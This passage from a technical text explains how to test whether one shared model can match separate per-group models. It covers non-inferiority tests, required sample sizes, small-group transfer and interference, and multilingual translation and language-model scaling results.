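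Finally, the model's match must not be due to luck. If developers test 20 joint models that all fall short, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to match, the chance that at least one appears to match is about 64% if their results are independent. The chance is lower when the models are scored on the same cases, because they tend to be lucky together. The remedy is to choose one model on validation cases and score it once on new cases. Laufer and Raghavan (2024) likewise find in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that formal definitions of a better alternative run into fundamental problems without held-out data to compare the models on.

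### How much each result should change the developers' minds

Suppose there are 200 problems like the one at hospitals A and B. In 100 of them, a joint model can match the references. In the other 100, a frontier makes a match impossible. The developers' search finds a match in 60 of the first 100. It also appears to find one in 5 of the second 100, because of chance or a fault in the comparison.

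The developers then see 65 matches, of which 60 are genuine, so a match raises the probability of "no frontier" from 50% to 92%. Of the 135 failures, 95 were caused by a frontier and in the other 40 the search missed a possible match, so a failure raises the probability of a frontier only to 70%.

A better search makes a failure much more informative:

| Matches found per 100 problems where one is possible | Probability of no frontier after a match | Probability of a frontier after a failure |
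|---|---|---|
| 30 | 86% | 58% |
| 60 | 92% | 70% |
| 90 | 95% | 90% |

How strongly a match supports "no frontier" depends mostly on the number of false matches, which is 5 here. If weak oracles or lucky selection raised that number to 30 while genuine matches stayed at 60, a match would bring the probability of "no frontier" to only 67%.

The probability of a frontier after a failed search also depends on the starting odds. Developers who think a match is possible in 80% of such problems should put that probability at 37% after the 60% search fails. They would still have more reason to keep looking than to conclude that the groups conflict.

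### Frontiers beyond the oracles

Even a genuine match does not show that the groups have nothing left to trade. Take two other hospitals, C and D, whose oracles have losses of 0.30 and 0.40. The developers find two joint models that beat both oracles:

| Model | Loss on C | Loss on D | Excess over C's oracle | Excess over D's oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First joint model | 0.25 | 0.39 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
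| Second joint model | 0.29 | 0.32 | −0.01 | −0.08 |

This can happen when each oracle learned from too few patients and the joint models gain from the other hospital's data.

Both joint models pass the oracle-matching test, so neither hospital has to accept worse predictions than its own oracle would give. The developers still have to choose between the models, because moving from the first to the second lowers D's loss by 0.07 and raises C's by 0.04. A third model might achieve both of the lower losses, 0.25 and 0.32, or the two models might already be on a frontier where reducing one hospital's loss means raising the other's. The match provides no evidence either way, because it compares the models only with what separate training achieved.

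The developers can replace each reference with the lowest loss that any model has reached on that hospital, 0.25 for C and 0.32 for D. Against these references, the first model has an excess of 0.07 on D and the second has an excess of 0.04 on C, so both models now fail with a tolerance of 0.02. This failure is as ambiguous as any other, but it bears on the relevant question of whether C and D still conflict once both are doing better than their oracles.

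### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

A joint model can be much worse than the oracle even when a standard significance test finds no difference between them. Suppose the oracle is right for 80 of 100 test patients and the joint model is right for 72 of another 100. The difference is not significant (p = 0.18), but the 95% confidence interval runs from the joint model being 4 points better to its being 20 points worse. With so few patients, the test would miss most differences that matter. Developers who treated a nonsignificant result as a match would therefore find one most easily for the groups with the fewest test patients.

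This mistake has a long history in medicine. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 reports, published between 1992 and 1996, that investigated whether treatments were equivalent or concluded that they were. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test for a difference was not significant. Only 23% used a suitable test with a margin set in advance.

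A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof by taking as its null hypothesis that the joint model is worse than the oracle by at least a margin, here the tolerance ε of the oracle-matching test. The joint model counts as a match only if the data reject that hypothesis. *Through the looking glass* explains, for clinical trials, that some margin is necessary because only an infinite sample could show exact equality.

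For one group, the procedure is short:

1. Score the oracle and the joint model on the same test cases.
2. For each case, subtract the oracle's loss from the joint model's.
3. Compute the mean difference and its standard error.
4. Declare a match if the mean plus 1.645 standard errors is below ε.

The factor 1.645 limits the chance of a false match to 5%. The European Medicines Agency's convention is stricter, with a limit of 2.5% and a factor of 1.96.

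The result can also be a clear failure or undecided. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points of accuracy, and the interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the estimated shortfall. An interval from 0.5 to 1.6 points is a match, even though the difference would be significant in an ordinary test. An interval from 3 to 6 points is a clear failure. An interval from 1 to 4 points is undecided, and developers should collect more test cases before they treat the result as evidence of a conflict.

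The margin should reflect how large a difference matters to the group, since a wide one can turn almost any result into a match. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, set a margin of 2 points in advance for its accuracy comparisons and recommends a smaller one where a wrong action is much worse than a review. The leakage audit used a margin about as large as the typical variation between training runs with different random seeds. With a margin that small, one run of each model is not enough, because another seed could reverse the result and the procedure above accounts only for chance in the choice of test cases.

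### How many test cases a match needs

The number of cases depends on the margin and on the test's power, which is its chance of recognizing a true match. Let p₁ and p₂ be the accuracies of the two models, and d the true shortfall of the joint model. *Clinical Trial Assessment Principles of National Class III Medical Devices in China* gives a standard formula for separate samples. For a 5% one-sided error and 80% power, it becomes

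n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (ε − d)².

If both models are right 80% of the time and the margin is 2 points, then n = 6.18 × 0.32 / 0.0004, or about 4,900 test cases for each model. The 2.5% error limit raises this to about 6,300. If the joint model is really 1 point worse than the oracle, which is still within the margin, the original 5% test needs about 20,000 cases per model to confirm the match with the same power.

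Scoring both models on the same cases usually reduces these numbers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that two models tend to find the same questions easy or hard, so much of the chance variation cancels when developers subtract one score from the other. For two equally accurate models, only the cases where exactly one of them is right add to the variation. If these make up a share q of all cases, the formula becomes

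n = 6.18 · q / ε².

When the models' errors are unrelated, q is 0.32 and the test again needs 4,900 cases, although both models can now be tested on the same cases. When the models disagree on only 10% of cases, the test needs about 1,500.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the saving from paired scoring for 40 pairs of language models on a public leaderboard. To detect a gap of the observed size, the formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as paired scoring, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. Kotawala also found that three of five common formulas and tools give half the correct number of questions if the user multiplies their result for separate samples by one minus the correlation between the models' scores.

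Related test cases further increase the number needed. Miller found that accounting for questions about the same passage tripled the standard error on a reading test, so the test would need about nine times as many questions for the same precision. Medical records can be related too. The EMBED mammography collection has 128,680 records from only 22,997 patients. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) provides a non-inferiority test for two models scored on the same clustered data.

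Small groups may not have the required number of test cases. Even if the Swiss hospital used all 123 of its patients as test cases and the models disagreed on only 10% of them, the smallest margin the test could support with 80% power would be about 7 points. The European Medicines Agency advises against choosing an arbitrary margin because a feasible trial can achieve it. It recommends acknowledging that the trial cannot meet the expected standard, and the same conclusion applies to a hospital of this size.

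### A match for every group at once

A joint model has to match every group's reference, so developers run one non-inferiority test per group and require all of them to pass. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) work out the error rates for this kind of rule, which Spotify uses to decide whether to release product changes.

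The 5% limit needs no correction for the number of groups. If the joint model falls short by at least the margin on some group, an overall false match can occur only if that group's own test gives a false match, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Adding more groups cannot increase this chance.

The power does need to be corrected for the number of groups, because each additional group is another chance for a good model to fail. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, a joint model that truly equals every oracle passes all G tests with probability 0.8^G. That is 64% for two groups and 11% for ten.

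Schultzberg and colleagues keep the overall power at 80% or more by dividing the permitted 20% chance of missing a true match among the groups. With ten groups, each test then needs 98% power. In the example with 80% accuracy, a 2-point margin and separate samples for each model, this raises the number of cases needed per model in each group from 4,900 to about 10,900.

When a test has low power, a failed match can give almost no evidence of a frontier. Suppose a search always finds a matching model when one exists, but the developers then test that model on ten groups with 80% power for each. They will confirm only 11% of the matches that exist. If the odds of a frontier were even before the test, a failure would raise its probability to about 52%. Developers who report a failed match should therefore report the power of the whole test and identify which groups had a clear shortfall.

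### What could support a claim of a real frontier

The strongest support is a proof that no permitted model can match the best result for every group. Wang and colleagues prove a lower limit on the benefit of splitting for group-blind models, and this limit can provide such a proof when groups need different answers to the same input.

Developers can sometimes use training results to prove that no model in a particular class can pass. A model that passes has an excess loss of at most ε on every group, so any weighted average of its excess losses is also at most ε. If the lowest average the class can achieve is above ε for even one set of weights, no model in the class can pass. At hospitals A and B, training with equal weights gave an average excess of 0.09. If that is the true minimum for the class, none of its models can achieve a match at a tolerance of 0.02.

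For logistic regression, training can find the minimum on the training data, so the only remaining doubt is how well those data represent the population. Training a neural network may stop at 0.09 even when a lower average is possible, so that result would not show that no single network can match the best result for every group.

If the model that minimizes the equally weighted loss fails the test, another model might still pass. Suppose the minimizer has excess losses of 0.03 and 0.00, so it fails at a tolerance of 0.02. A model with 0.018 on both groups would pass, and it might exist, because the minimum only rules out models whose average excess loss is below 0.015. Trying many weights does not always find such a model. Hu and colleagues prove, for linear networks that share a layer between tasks, that weighted sums cannot in general reach every point on the Pareto frontier.

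*Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) illustrates this with two artificial losses. One solution has a loss of 0.63 on both tasks. Solutions at the extremes have almost no loss on one task and about 0.98 on the other, so the equally weighted average of the two losses is about 0.49. Minimizing the average therefore favours the extremes, and 100 runs with different weights produced only extreme solutions. Someone who saw only those runs would conclude that one task had to have a very high loss.

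Without a proof, the best evidence for a frontier is a failure that persists as the search improves. Developers can record the lowest worst-group excess loss as they increase the model's size, the training time and the range of objectives. If the loss falls from 0.10 to 0.06 to 0.03, they have reason to keep searching, but a frontier becomes more plausible if the loss stays near 0.08 through several substantial improvements to the search.

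Repeating a failed search helps only to the extent that the new search could find a match the first one missed. Suppose two searches each find 60% of possible matches, and their failures are independent. If the probability of a frontier is 70% after the first search fails, it rises to 85% after the second fails. If the second search always misses the same matches as the first, the probability stays at 70%.

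Research on translation models shows that different methods can all miss the same better models. Choi and colleagues report that, in earlier comparisons, none of the specialized methods for training on several tasks had improved on the frontier from fixed task weights, even when some tasks had much less data than others. They then improved on it by changing the order of training. Trying more methods like the earlier ones might never have revealed these better models.

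In *Multi-task problems are not multi-objective*, a tuned joint model with equal weights nearly matched the single-task models on images of digits. Some methods designed to produce a range of trade-offs no longer produced one after tuning, which suggests that their apparent frontier had come from poor training. On similar images of clothing, the gap to the single-task models was larger, and the paper concludes that these two tasks compete. That conclusion is less secure, because the joint model may have been too small, or a training method that nobody had tried might have closed the gap.

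A statistical stopping rule can show when more searching of one kind would gain little. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) considers a firm that retrains a model with different random seeds to find one that disadvantages a protected group less. The paper's algorithm computes an upper bound, valid with high probability, on how much further retraining could gain. When the bound is small, the firm can stop retraining and present the bound to a court. A similar bound for the oracle-matching test could show that new seeds are unlikely to produce a match. It would not rule out a match from a new input, a larger model or a different objective.

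## Small groups and help from other groups' data

At hospitals C and D, two joint models beat both oracles because each oracle was trained on too few patients. Oracles for small groups are especially likely to have this problem, whereas a joint model also learns from other groups' cases. Transfer is the gain a group gets from those cases, and interference is the loss when those cases pull the model away from what works for the group.

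The oracle-matching test sees only the difference between the two:

joint model's loss − oracle's loss = interference − transfer.

A match can therefore mean that the groups hardly compete, or that they do compete and transfer makes up for it.

### A conflict that twenty patients can hide

Suppose a hospital with 180 patients shares a model with a clinic that has 20. The model predicts the same constant for every patient and is scored by squared error. The true average outcome is 0 at the hospital and 0.2 at the clinic, and outcomes have a variance of 1 at each.

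The best constant prediction for each site is its true average. An average estimated from n patients has an expected excess loss of 1/n, which is 0.006 for the hospital's oracle and 0.050 for the clinic's. The joint model predicts the average of all 200 patients, which has an expected value of 0.02. Its expected excess loss at the clinic is about 0.037, with 0.032 from missing the clinic's true average by 0.18 and 1/200 = 0.005 from sampling error.

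| Constant | Excess loss, hospital | Excess loss, clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Each site's own average, 180 and 20 patients | 0.006 | 0.050 |
| Average of all 200 patients | 0.005 | 0.037 |
| Each site's own average, unlimited data | 0 | 0 |
| Best shared constant, unlimited data | 0.010 | 0.010 |

With a tolerance of 0.002, the joint model matches both oracles. No constant could match them with unlimited data, because even the best one, 0.1, has an excess loss of 0.010 at both sites. The sites conflict just as much when the clinic has only 20 patients, but the clinic then gains more from transfer (0.045) than it loses to interference (0.032), so comparing the joint model with the oracles doesn't reveal the conflict.

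### When separate models do harm

The guarantee that separate models are never worse than a shared one fails when samples are limited. Wang and colleagues show that the benefit of splitting can then be negative on new cases.

Their Theorem 4 calculates the upper and lower limits of Theorem 3 from the training cases instead of the true distribution, and widens them in both directions by an error term, Ω. The benefit lies between the widened limits with high probability.

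The error term Ω is roughly √(D/n), where n is the size of the smallest group. D is the VC dimension, which measures the complexity of a model class by the largest number of cases it can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with 10 inputs, D is 11.

Suppose the separate models disagree on 20% of cases and make no training errors, and the groups have the same inputs. Without Ω, the benefit of splitting would be between 0.10 and 0.20. If group A has 10,000 patients and B has 100, Ω is about √(11/100) = 0.33, and the benefit can be anywhere from −0.23 to 0.53. A's patients don't narrow this range. If B also has 10,000 patients, Ω is about 0.033 and the benefit is between 0.07 and 0.23, so splitting helps.

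These rough figures leave out constants and logarithms. The exact term is

Ω = 4 · max_g √((2D · ln(6n_g) + 2 · ln(8/δ)) / n_g),

where δ is the permitted chance that the limits fail. With δ at 5%, Ω is 4.9 for 100 patients and 0.64 for 10,000. Since no loss here can exceed 1, the limits are of no use at either size, and it takes about 550,000 patients per group to bring Ω down to 0.1. The theorem identifies what makes splitting risky, but a hospital has to find out by experiment whether splitting would help its own patients.

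### Simulated groups and COVID-19 patients

Do, Nandi and colleagues (2021) ran such experiments with logistic regression in *A Joint Fairness Model with Applications to Risk Predictions for Under-represented Populations*. Their joint fairness model gives each group its own coefficients but adds penalties that pull the groups' coefficients and error rates towards each other. They compared it with separate models for each group and with a single model that has one set of coefficients plus a group indicator.

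In one simulation, the majority had 500 training cases and the minority 200. Each group's outcome depended on 40 of 100 features, and the researchers varied how many of those 40 the groups shared, from none to all. When the groups shared few, the single model did worse on the majority than the majority's separate model, and worse on the minority than the joint fairness model. When they shared most, the joint fairness model beat the minority's separate model and did about as well as the single model.

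In another simulation, the groups shared half of the relevant features and the minority grew from 50 to 300 cases. The joint fairness model had its largest advantage for the minority when that group was smallest. The single model got worse for the majority as the minority grew, even though the majority's data had not changed, which shows that the added minority data interfered with the majority's predictions.

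Do and colleagues also predicted deaths among 11,594 COVID-19 patients aged 50 or over. The table gives each model's AUC, the chance that it assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.

| Age | Patients | Deaths | Separate models | Single model | Joint fairness model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–64 | 5,905 | 262 | 0.838 | 0.855 | 0.852 |
| 65–74 | 2,946 | 329 | 0.773 | 0.786 | 0.791 |
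| 75–84 | 1,814 | 344 | 0.709 | 0.735 | 0.736 |
| 85 and over | 929 | 307 | 0.649 | 0.659 | 0.672 |

The separate models did worst in every age group, even the one with the most patients. That group had the fewest deaths, so its model had few examples of death to learn from.

If the separate models were the oracles, the single model would match all of them, but for the oldest patients its AUC is 0.013 below that of the joint fairness model. Two of the inputs, dementia and high body mass index, suggest why. Only 0.6% of patients aged 50 to 64 had dementia, too few for their separate model to detect its effect, but the joint fairness model found a similar effect at every age, which is an example of transfer between groups. A high body mass index was associated with a higher risk of death in patients under 75, but the effect was weaker or even reversed in the oldest, so one coefficient cannot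 suit everyone. The gap of 0.013 does not measure only interference, because the researchers also tuned the two models by different criteria.

### Model size and noisy labels can also weaken an oracle

Overfitting depends on the number of parameters as well as the number of cases. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) analyse this in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* for ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. When the penalty is close to zero and there are enough features, test error peaks when the model has about as many parameters as training cases.

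Oracles and joint models reach this peak in error at different sizes. With 10,000 cases split equally between two groups, each oracle's error peaks at 5,000 parameters and the joint model's at 10,000. Comparing them at either size would therefore make whichever is at its peak look too weak. Developers can avoid this by tuning the penalty for each model and comparing the models at several sizes.

Subramonian and colleagues also show that an oracle can be weak because its training labels are noisy. They coloured images of handwritten digits red or green at random and trained neural networks to tell low digits from high ones. In the training data, they flipped 5% of the red digits' labels and 25% of the green digits'. The gap in error between the colours grew large during training when each colour had its own network, but stayed small with a single network, which the researchers attribute to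 the red digits' better labels. The correct answer does not depend on colour, so matching the green oracle would not show whether one network can serve groups that need different answers.

### How few cases are too few to detect a gain

In *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022) prove limits on how well any statistical test can determine whether each group's own model is better for that group. They ask whether a group-aware classifier is more accurate than a group-blind one by at least ε for every group. Each yes-or-no attribute, such as sex or HIV status, doubles the number of groups.

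A well-known result concerns a dataset with one record for each of 8 billion people and a required gain of 1 percentage point. Nineteen binary attributes divide these people into 524,288 groups of about 15,000, and no test is reliable for every possible distribution of the data. With 50,000 records, this happens with more than three attributes.

The published lower limit on the probability of error jumps from 13% with 18 attributes to 97% with 19. Monteiro Paes and colleagues define this probability as the average of the false positive and false negative rates, but a coin toss has an average of 50%, so 97% only makes sense as the sum of the two. Cornelis and colleagues later derived a tighter limit that never exceeds 50%. From it they calculate how many cases each group needs before any test could keep the average error at or below 25%. For k yes-or-no attributes and groups of equal size,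 the number is

n = ln(2^k + 1) / ln(1 + ε²).

| Required gain | Cases per group, 2 groups | Cases per group, 8 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 11,000 | 22,000 |
| 2 percentage points | 2,700 | 5,500 |
| 5 percentage points | 440 | 880 |

By this formula, 50,000 records are enough for only one attribute, not three, when the gain is 1 point. The formula covers the hardest situation, in which exactly one of the two models is right on each case. If that happens on only 10% of cases, the general theorem behind the formula requires about a tenth as many records. These are minimums, and a particular test may need more. They also apply when comparing an oracle with a joint model, because the proof uses only the difference between two models' losses on each case.

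In an example from intensive care, Cornelis and colleagues predicted which patients would stay longer than three days, with and without age and race as inputs. Adding age and race lowered the overall error rate by 0.3 points but raised it by 2.2 points for the 696 non-white patients aged 18 to 45. When the required gain is 0.2 points, every possible test has a worst-case average error above 40%, so the data cannot establish a gain that small for every group. When the researchers instead predicted the length of stay as a number, the lower limit on the test's worst-case average error fell below 5%. A numerical outcome can make small differences between models easier to detect.

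### Small samples also move the frontier

A shortage of data also weakens the joint model. Fallah and colleagues study this for a linear model that two groups must share. The developers weight group A's loss by w and group B's by 1 − w, and aim for the point on the Pareto frontier with the lowest weighted loss. With a finite sample, their model has a higher weighted loss than that point. A frontier that they trace from trained models therefore partly reflects how much data they had.

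If the inputs vary equally in both groups and the developers know how they vary, the expected extra loss is roughly proportional to

w²/n_A + (1 − w)²/n_B.

With equal weights, the extra loss is 0.0028 for 900 patients from A and 100 from B, and 0.0010 for 500 from each. Splitting the same total evenly cuts it to a little over a third. The extra loss is the same for both groups here, so a shortage of B's patients also makes predictions worse for A, whereas with separate oracles it would affect only B. If A's inputs vary more widely than B's, the extra loss is larger for A, even when B supplied fewer patients.

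Fallah and colleagues use this to derive a rule for collecting data. Developers should sample each group in proportion to its weight multiplied by a measure of how widely its inputs vary. When they also have to estimate how the inputs vary, and the groups need very different coefficients, they should make the sample sizes more even than the weights. The paper also gives a confidence band for the whole frontier. The band narrows with the square root of the group sizes, and developers can use it to check whether an apparent trade-off is larger than the sampling uncertainty.

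### Remedies for weak oracles

Each remedy replaces the separate oracle's loss with a different reference, which changes what the test measures. The table shows the result of each remedy for the clinic with 20 patients.

| Reference | Clinic's excess loss | Question for the joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate oracle | 0.050 | Is the clinic worse off than it would be alone, with its present data? |
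| Oracle trained on all data, then tuned to the clinic | 0.024 | Would the clinic do better with its own version of a shared model? |
| Better of the separate and joint candidates | 0.037 | Has anyone already trained a better model for the clinic? |
| Learning curve extended to unlimited data | 0 | Would the sites still conflict if data were plentiful? |
| Separate oracle, 200 patients from each site | 0.005 | Do the sites conflict when both have the same, larger amount of data? |

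A tuned oracle learns from every group's data before it adapts to one group, so it also benefits from transfer. In the example, the best mixture for the clinic is about half its own average and half the hospital's. No shared constant made by weighting the two averages comes within 0.002 of both sites' tuned oracles, so the conflict between the sites becomes visible. The figure of 0.024 is optimistic because it assumes the developers know the best mixture, which in practice they would have to choose using 20 patients.

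*Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups* (Smolyak, Paulson and Bjarnadóttir, 2024) uses a similar idea in a regression method called FAIR. It fits coefficients for a large group, adds corrections for each small group, and penalizes the corrections separately. In the main simulation, the groups had 300 and 100 cases and differed in 3 of 10 relevant coefficients. FAIR predicted the small group's outcomes better than a separate model or a single model with a group indicator. The separate model caught up as the researchers made more coefficients differ, because the large group's data became less informative about the small group. FAIR also had the lowest error when the researchers used data from 2,000 respiratory patients to help predict how long 200 injury patients stayed in hospital.

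Another remedy is to use the better of two candidates, the joint model or the group's separate model, as the reference for each group. This remedy takes the least work if the developers have already trained both models, and Konti and colleagues used a version of it. However, a joint model can end up being compared with itself. In the example, the average of all 200 patients has a lower loss than the separate oracle at both sites, so it becomes its own reference at both. The remedy is more useful with several different joint candidates. For the COVID-19 patients, taking the best AUC in each age group as the reference would leave the single model 0.013 short for the oldest group, while the joint fairness model would be at most 0.003 short for any group. But the joint fairness model has separate coefficients for each age group, so it may not count as one model.

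**Extended learning curves.** Extrapolating learning curves comes closest to testing shared capacity, because it tries to remove the effect of sample size. Developers have to extend the joint model's curve as well, increasing every group's data in the same proportion. If they compare an extrapolated oracle with today's joint model, they will mistake a lack of data for a conflict between groups. The smallest groups need extrapolation most but have the least data for fitting a curve. At the Swiss hospital, where even the present reference was unreliable, a curve fitted to still smaller samples would be close to guesswork.

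Equal sample sizes stop one group's oracle from being weaker than another's merely because it had less data. They don't remove transfer between groups, because a joint model for two groups still learns from twice as many cases as each oracle. With 20 patients from each site, a shared average has an expected excess loss of 0.035, compared with 0.050 for each oracle, so it passes the test. With 200 from each, its expected excess loss is 0.0125, compared with 0.005 for each oracle, so it fails. Developers should therefore equalize the groups by collecting more cases from the small one, because discarding cases from the large one would weaken its oracle and could hide a conflict there too.

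The references can give different results. If a joint model matches the clinic's separate oracle but not its tuned one, the clinic gains from sharing data but would gain more from its own version of the shared model. The developers can decide whether that version is worth its cost even if they don't know whether the conflict would persist with unlimited data.

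## Model size and data mix: evidence from multilingual models

A joint model can perform worse than the oracles because it is too small, even when every group has plenty of data. For example, four oracles with 10 million parameters each have 40 million in total, so a joint model with 10 million is at a disadvantage.

Developers can match the joint model to the oracles in size per model, total size, data per group or training compute, but not in all four at once. Researchers commonly estimate training compute as six operations per parameter for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose each of the four oracles serves one language and trains on 200 million tokens. The developers could then compare them with any of these joint models:

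| Joint model's parameters | Tokens per language | Training compute, compared with all four oracles | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 200 million | the same | Does a language lose by sharing a model of this size? |
| 10 million | 50 million | a quarter | What does it lose if the languages also share one oracle's training budget? |
| 40 million | 200 million | four times | Can one network replace four without taking up more storage? |
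| 40 million | 50 million | the same | Is one model or four the better use of fixed storage and compute? |

A joint model that falls short of the oracles in the first row might still match them at 40 million parameters. In the second row it also sees a quarter as much of each language, so a failure could come from less training on each language instead of shared parameters. The third row is the best check of whether the groups can share capacity. It also takes the most compute, because the joint model needs four times the training compute and, once in use, four times as much compute per token as an oracle.

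Much of the evidence on model size and data mix comes from multilingual models. When a model of fixed size is trained on more languages, its performance on the existing ones often drops, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality.

### Translation models and their two-language oracles

Translation researchers have in effect run the oracle-matching test on a large scale, by comparing one model for many languages with a separate model for each language pair. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, measure the difference as

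I = (L_bi − L_multi) / L_bi,

where L_bi is the loss of a model that translates only from English into one language, and L_multi is the loss of a joint model on the same language. The two-language model is the oracle, so I is the joint model's excess over the reference, divided by the reference and with the sign reversed. If the oracle has a loss of 2.0 and the joint model 2.1, I is −0.05. Shaham and colleagues call negative values interference and positive values synergy, so both words refer here to the net effect.

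The experiments covered 15 languages, from Gujarati with 156,000 sentence pairs to Czech with 52 million, and models with 11, 44, 176 and 704 million parameters. Every run was limited to 100,000 training steps, so a joint model had to divide one oracle's training budget among all its languages, roughly as in the second row of the table.

To separate the possible causes, the experiments kept all 15.2 million English–Spanish pairs and added between 1.9 million and 122 million pairs in French, Czech, Russian and Chinese. When 15 million of the 75 million pairs were Spanish, interference was severe at 11 million and 44 million parameters. It disappeared at 176 million, and at about 705 million the joint model did clearly better than the Spanish oracle. The languages and the data mix were the same at every size, so the small models fell short because of their size.

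The effect of model size depended on the amount of data. A 176-million-parameter model with all the Spanish data showed nearly the same pattern as a 44-million-parameter model with a quarter of it. With a quarter of the Spanish data, the largest model lowered its Spanish loss by over 10% when the other languages supplied 32 times as much data as Spanish did. Translation into English suffered much less interference, which occurred only in the smallest model and only when the total data was very large.

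The number of languages had little effect in itself. Shaham and colleagues divided a fixed amount of other data among one, four or fourteen languages, and the results hardly changed when they used the full Spanish data. Similarity between languages also mattered little. French helped Spanish more than Chinese did when Spanish had only 118,000 pairs, but the difference shrank with the full data.

### Sampling temperature

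The developers of a joint model also choose how often it sees each language. In translation they usually do so with a sampling temperature T. If language i has D_i sentence pairs, its share of training is proportional to

D_i^(1/T).

At T = 1, each language keeps its natural share. Higher temperatures favour the small languages, much as a larger group weight would. For these 15 languages, raising T from 1 to 5 cuts Czech's share from 27% to 11% and increases Gujarati's from 0.08% to 3.5%.

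The table shows some of the BLEU scores that Shaham and colleagues published. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and higher is better.

| Model | Czech | Russian | German | Estonian | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracles, 11 million parameters each | 19.6 | 24.2 | 24.1 | 17.5 | 1.6 |
| Oracles, 176 million each | 23.1 | 28.8 | 25.9 | 17.1 | 1.0 |
| Oracles, 704 million each | 22.9 | 28.5 | 25.8 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
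| Joint, 176 million, T = 2 | 22.1 | 26.5 | 25.7 | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Joint, 704 million, T = 1 | 23.4 | 29.4 | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.3 |
| Joint, 704 million, T = 5 | 21.9 | 27.5 | 26.7 | 20.4 | 13.0 |

At T = 1, the largest joint model beats the oracles of every size in all 15 languages, so it passes the test even with zero tolerance. Its narrowest lead, 0.3 points for Czech, could be due to chance. At T = 5, the same architecture trained on the same data scores 0.3 to 1.1 points below the 704-million-parameter oracles in the five languages with the most data. Many earlier researchers had used T = 5. Anyone who tested only that setting would have seen a trade-off between large and small languages that disappears at T = 1. Shaham and colleagues suggest that some earlier reports of severe interference came from settings like this.

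The smallest joint model behaves differently. Raising T from 1 to 5 lowers its Czech score from 16.7 to 14.5 and raises its Gujarati score from 2.5 to 9.2. Changing the mix improves some languages only by making others worse. At T = 1, the model scores below the same-size oracles in 13 of 15 languages.

How the joint model with 176 million parameters compares with the oracles depends on whether each oracle, or the whole set together, is about its size. It falls up to 2.3 points short of oracles of its own size in the seven languages with the most data, but it beats the 11-million-parameter oracles, which total 165 million parameters, in all 15 languages. These counts leave out the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers. Including them would favor the joint model, because each oracle needs its own table. By a rough calculation, the 15 small oracles would then have 410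 million parameters in total and the joint model 240 million.

However, some of these oracles are weak. The Gujarati ones barely translate, so beating them shows transfer but is weak evidence about shared capacity. The large languages provide better evidence, but their 704-million-parameter oracles do no better on average than the 176-million-parameter ones. Shaham and colleagues trained all their models with nearly the same settings, so large oracles tuned for one language might have been harder to match.

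### How much larger the joint model needs to be

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, estimate how much size and data a language model needs when it takes on more languages. They trained models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 50 languages, with equal amounts of each. For K languages, N parameters and D_t training tokens in language t, they fitted the loss

L(K, N, D_t) = L_∞ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D_t^β.

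L_∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The second and third terms are the losses from limited model size and limited data. The exponents φ and ψ describe how these two terms change as the number of languages grows.

The fitted values are φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. If a model goes from one language to four while its size and its data per language stay the same, the size term is multiplied by 4^0.11, or 1.16, because the languages share the parameters. The data term is multiplied by 4^(−0.04), or 0.95, because training on each language helps with the others. In a small model with plenty of data, the size term dominates and each language does worse overall. A language can do better in a large model with little data, where the data term dominates.

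Longpre and colleagues also calculate how to keep the loss unchanged with the least compute as languages are added. Four times as many languages need 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens, which is 32% fewer tokens per language. This suggests replacing the four oracles, with 10 million parameters each, with a joint model of about 14 million parameters instead of storing 40 million. The benefit is almost entirely in storage, because training the joint model takes 1.4 × 2.74 = 3.8 times the compute of training one oracle, compared with 4 times for training all four.

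The figure of 14 million is only a rough guide at this scale. The smallest model in the study has 9.0 million parameters, and by its published dimensions 8.3 million of them are in the embeddings, which leaves only about 0.7 million in the rest of the network for the languages to share.

The law also rests on an assumption that matters for the oracle-matching test. L_∞ does not depend on K, so in the formula the penalty for sharing a model disappears when the model is large enough and has enough data. Longpre and colleagues measured how fast the penalty falls over the sizes they tried, but the formula has no term for any part of it that might be permanent.

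It also treats all languages alike, although some help each other more than others. In models trained half on one language and half on another, languages that shared a script or family helped each other more on average. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Poorly matched pairs interfered with each other less in larger models.

### When lost data looks like lost capacity

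Adding a language to a fixed training budget leaves less data for the others. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, separated this effect from competition for parameters. They trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages and varied the share of English in two ways.

In the first experiment, the total stayed at 100 billion tokens, so every additional English token replaced one from another language. For the smaller model, the loss on the other languages was stable until English made up about 40% of the data, and then rose. In the second experiment, the other languages kept 90 billion tokens and English tokens were added to those. The loss on the other languages then barely changed, even when English reached 60% of the data. The larger model showed a similar pattern. The loss in the first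 experiment therefore rose mainly because the other languages had less data. A developer who ran only that experiment could have wrongly concluded that they were competing with English for capacity.

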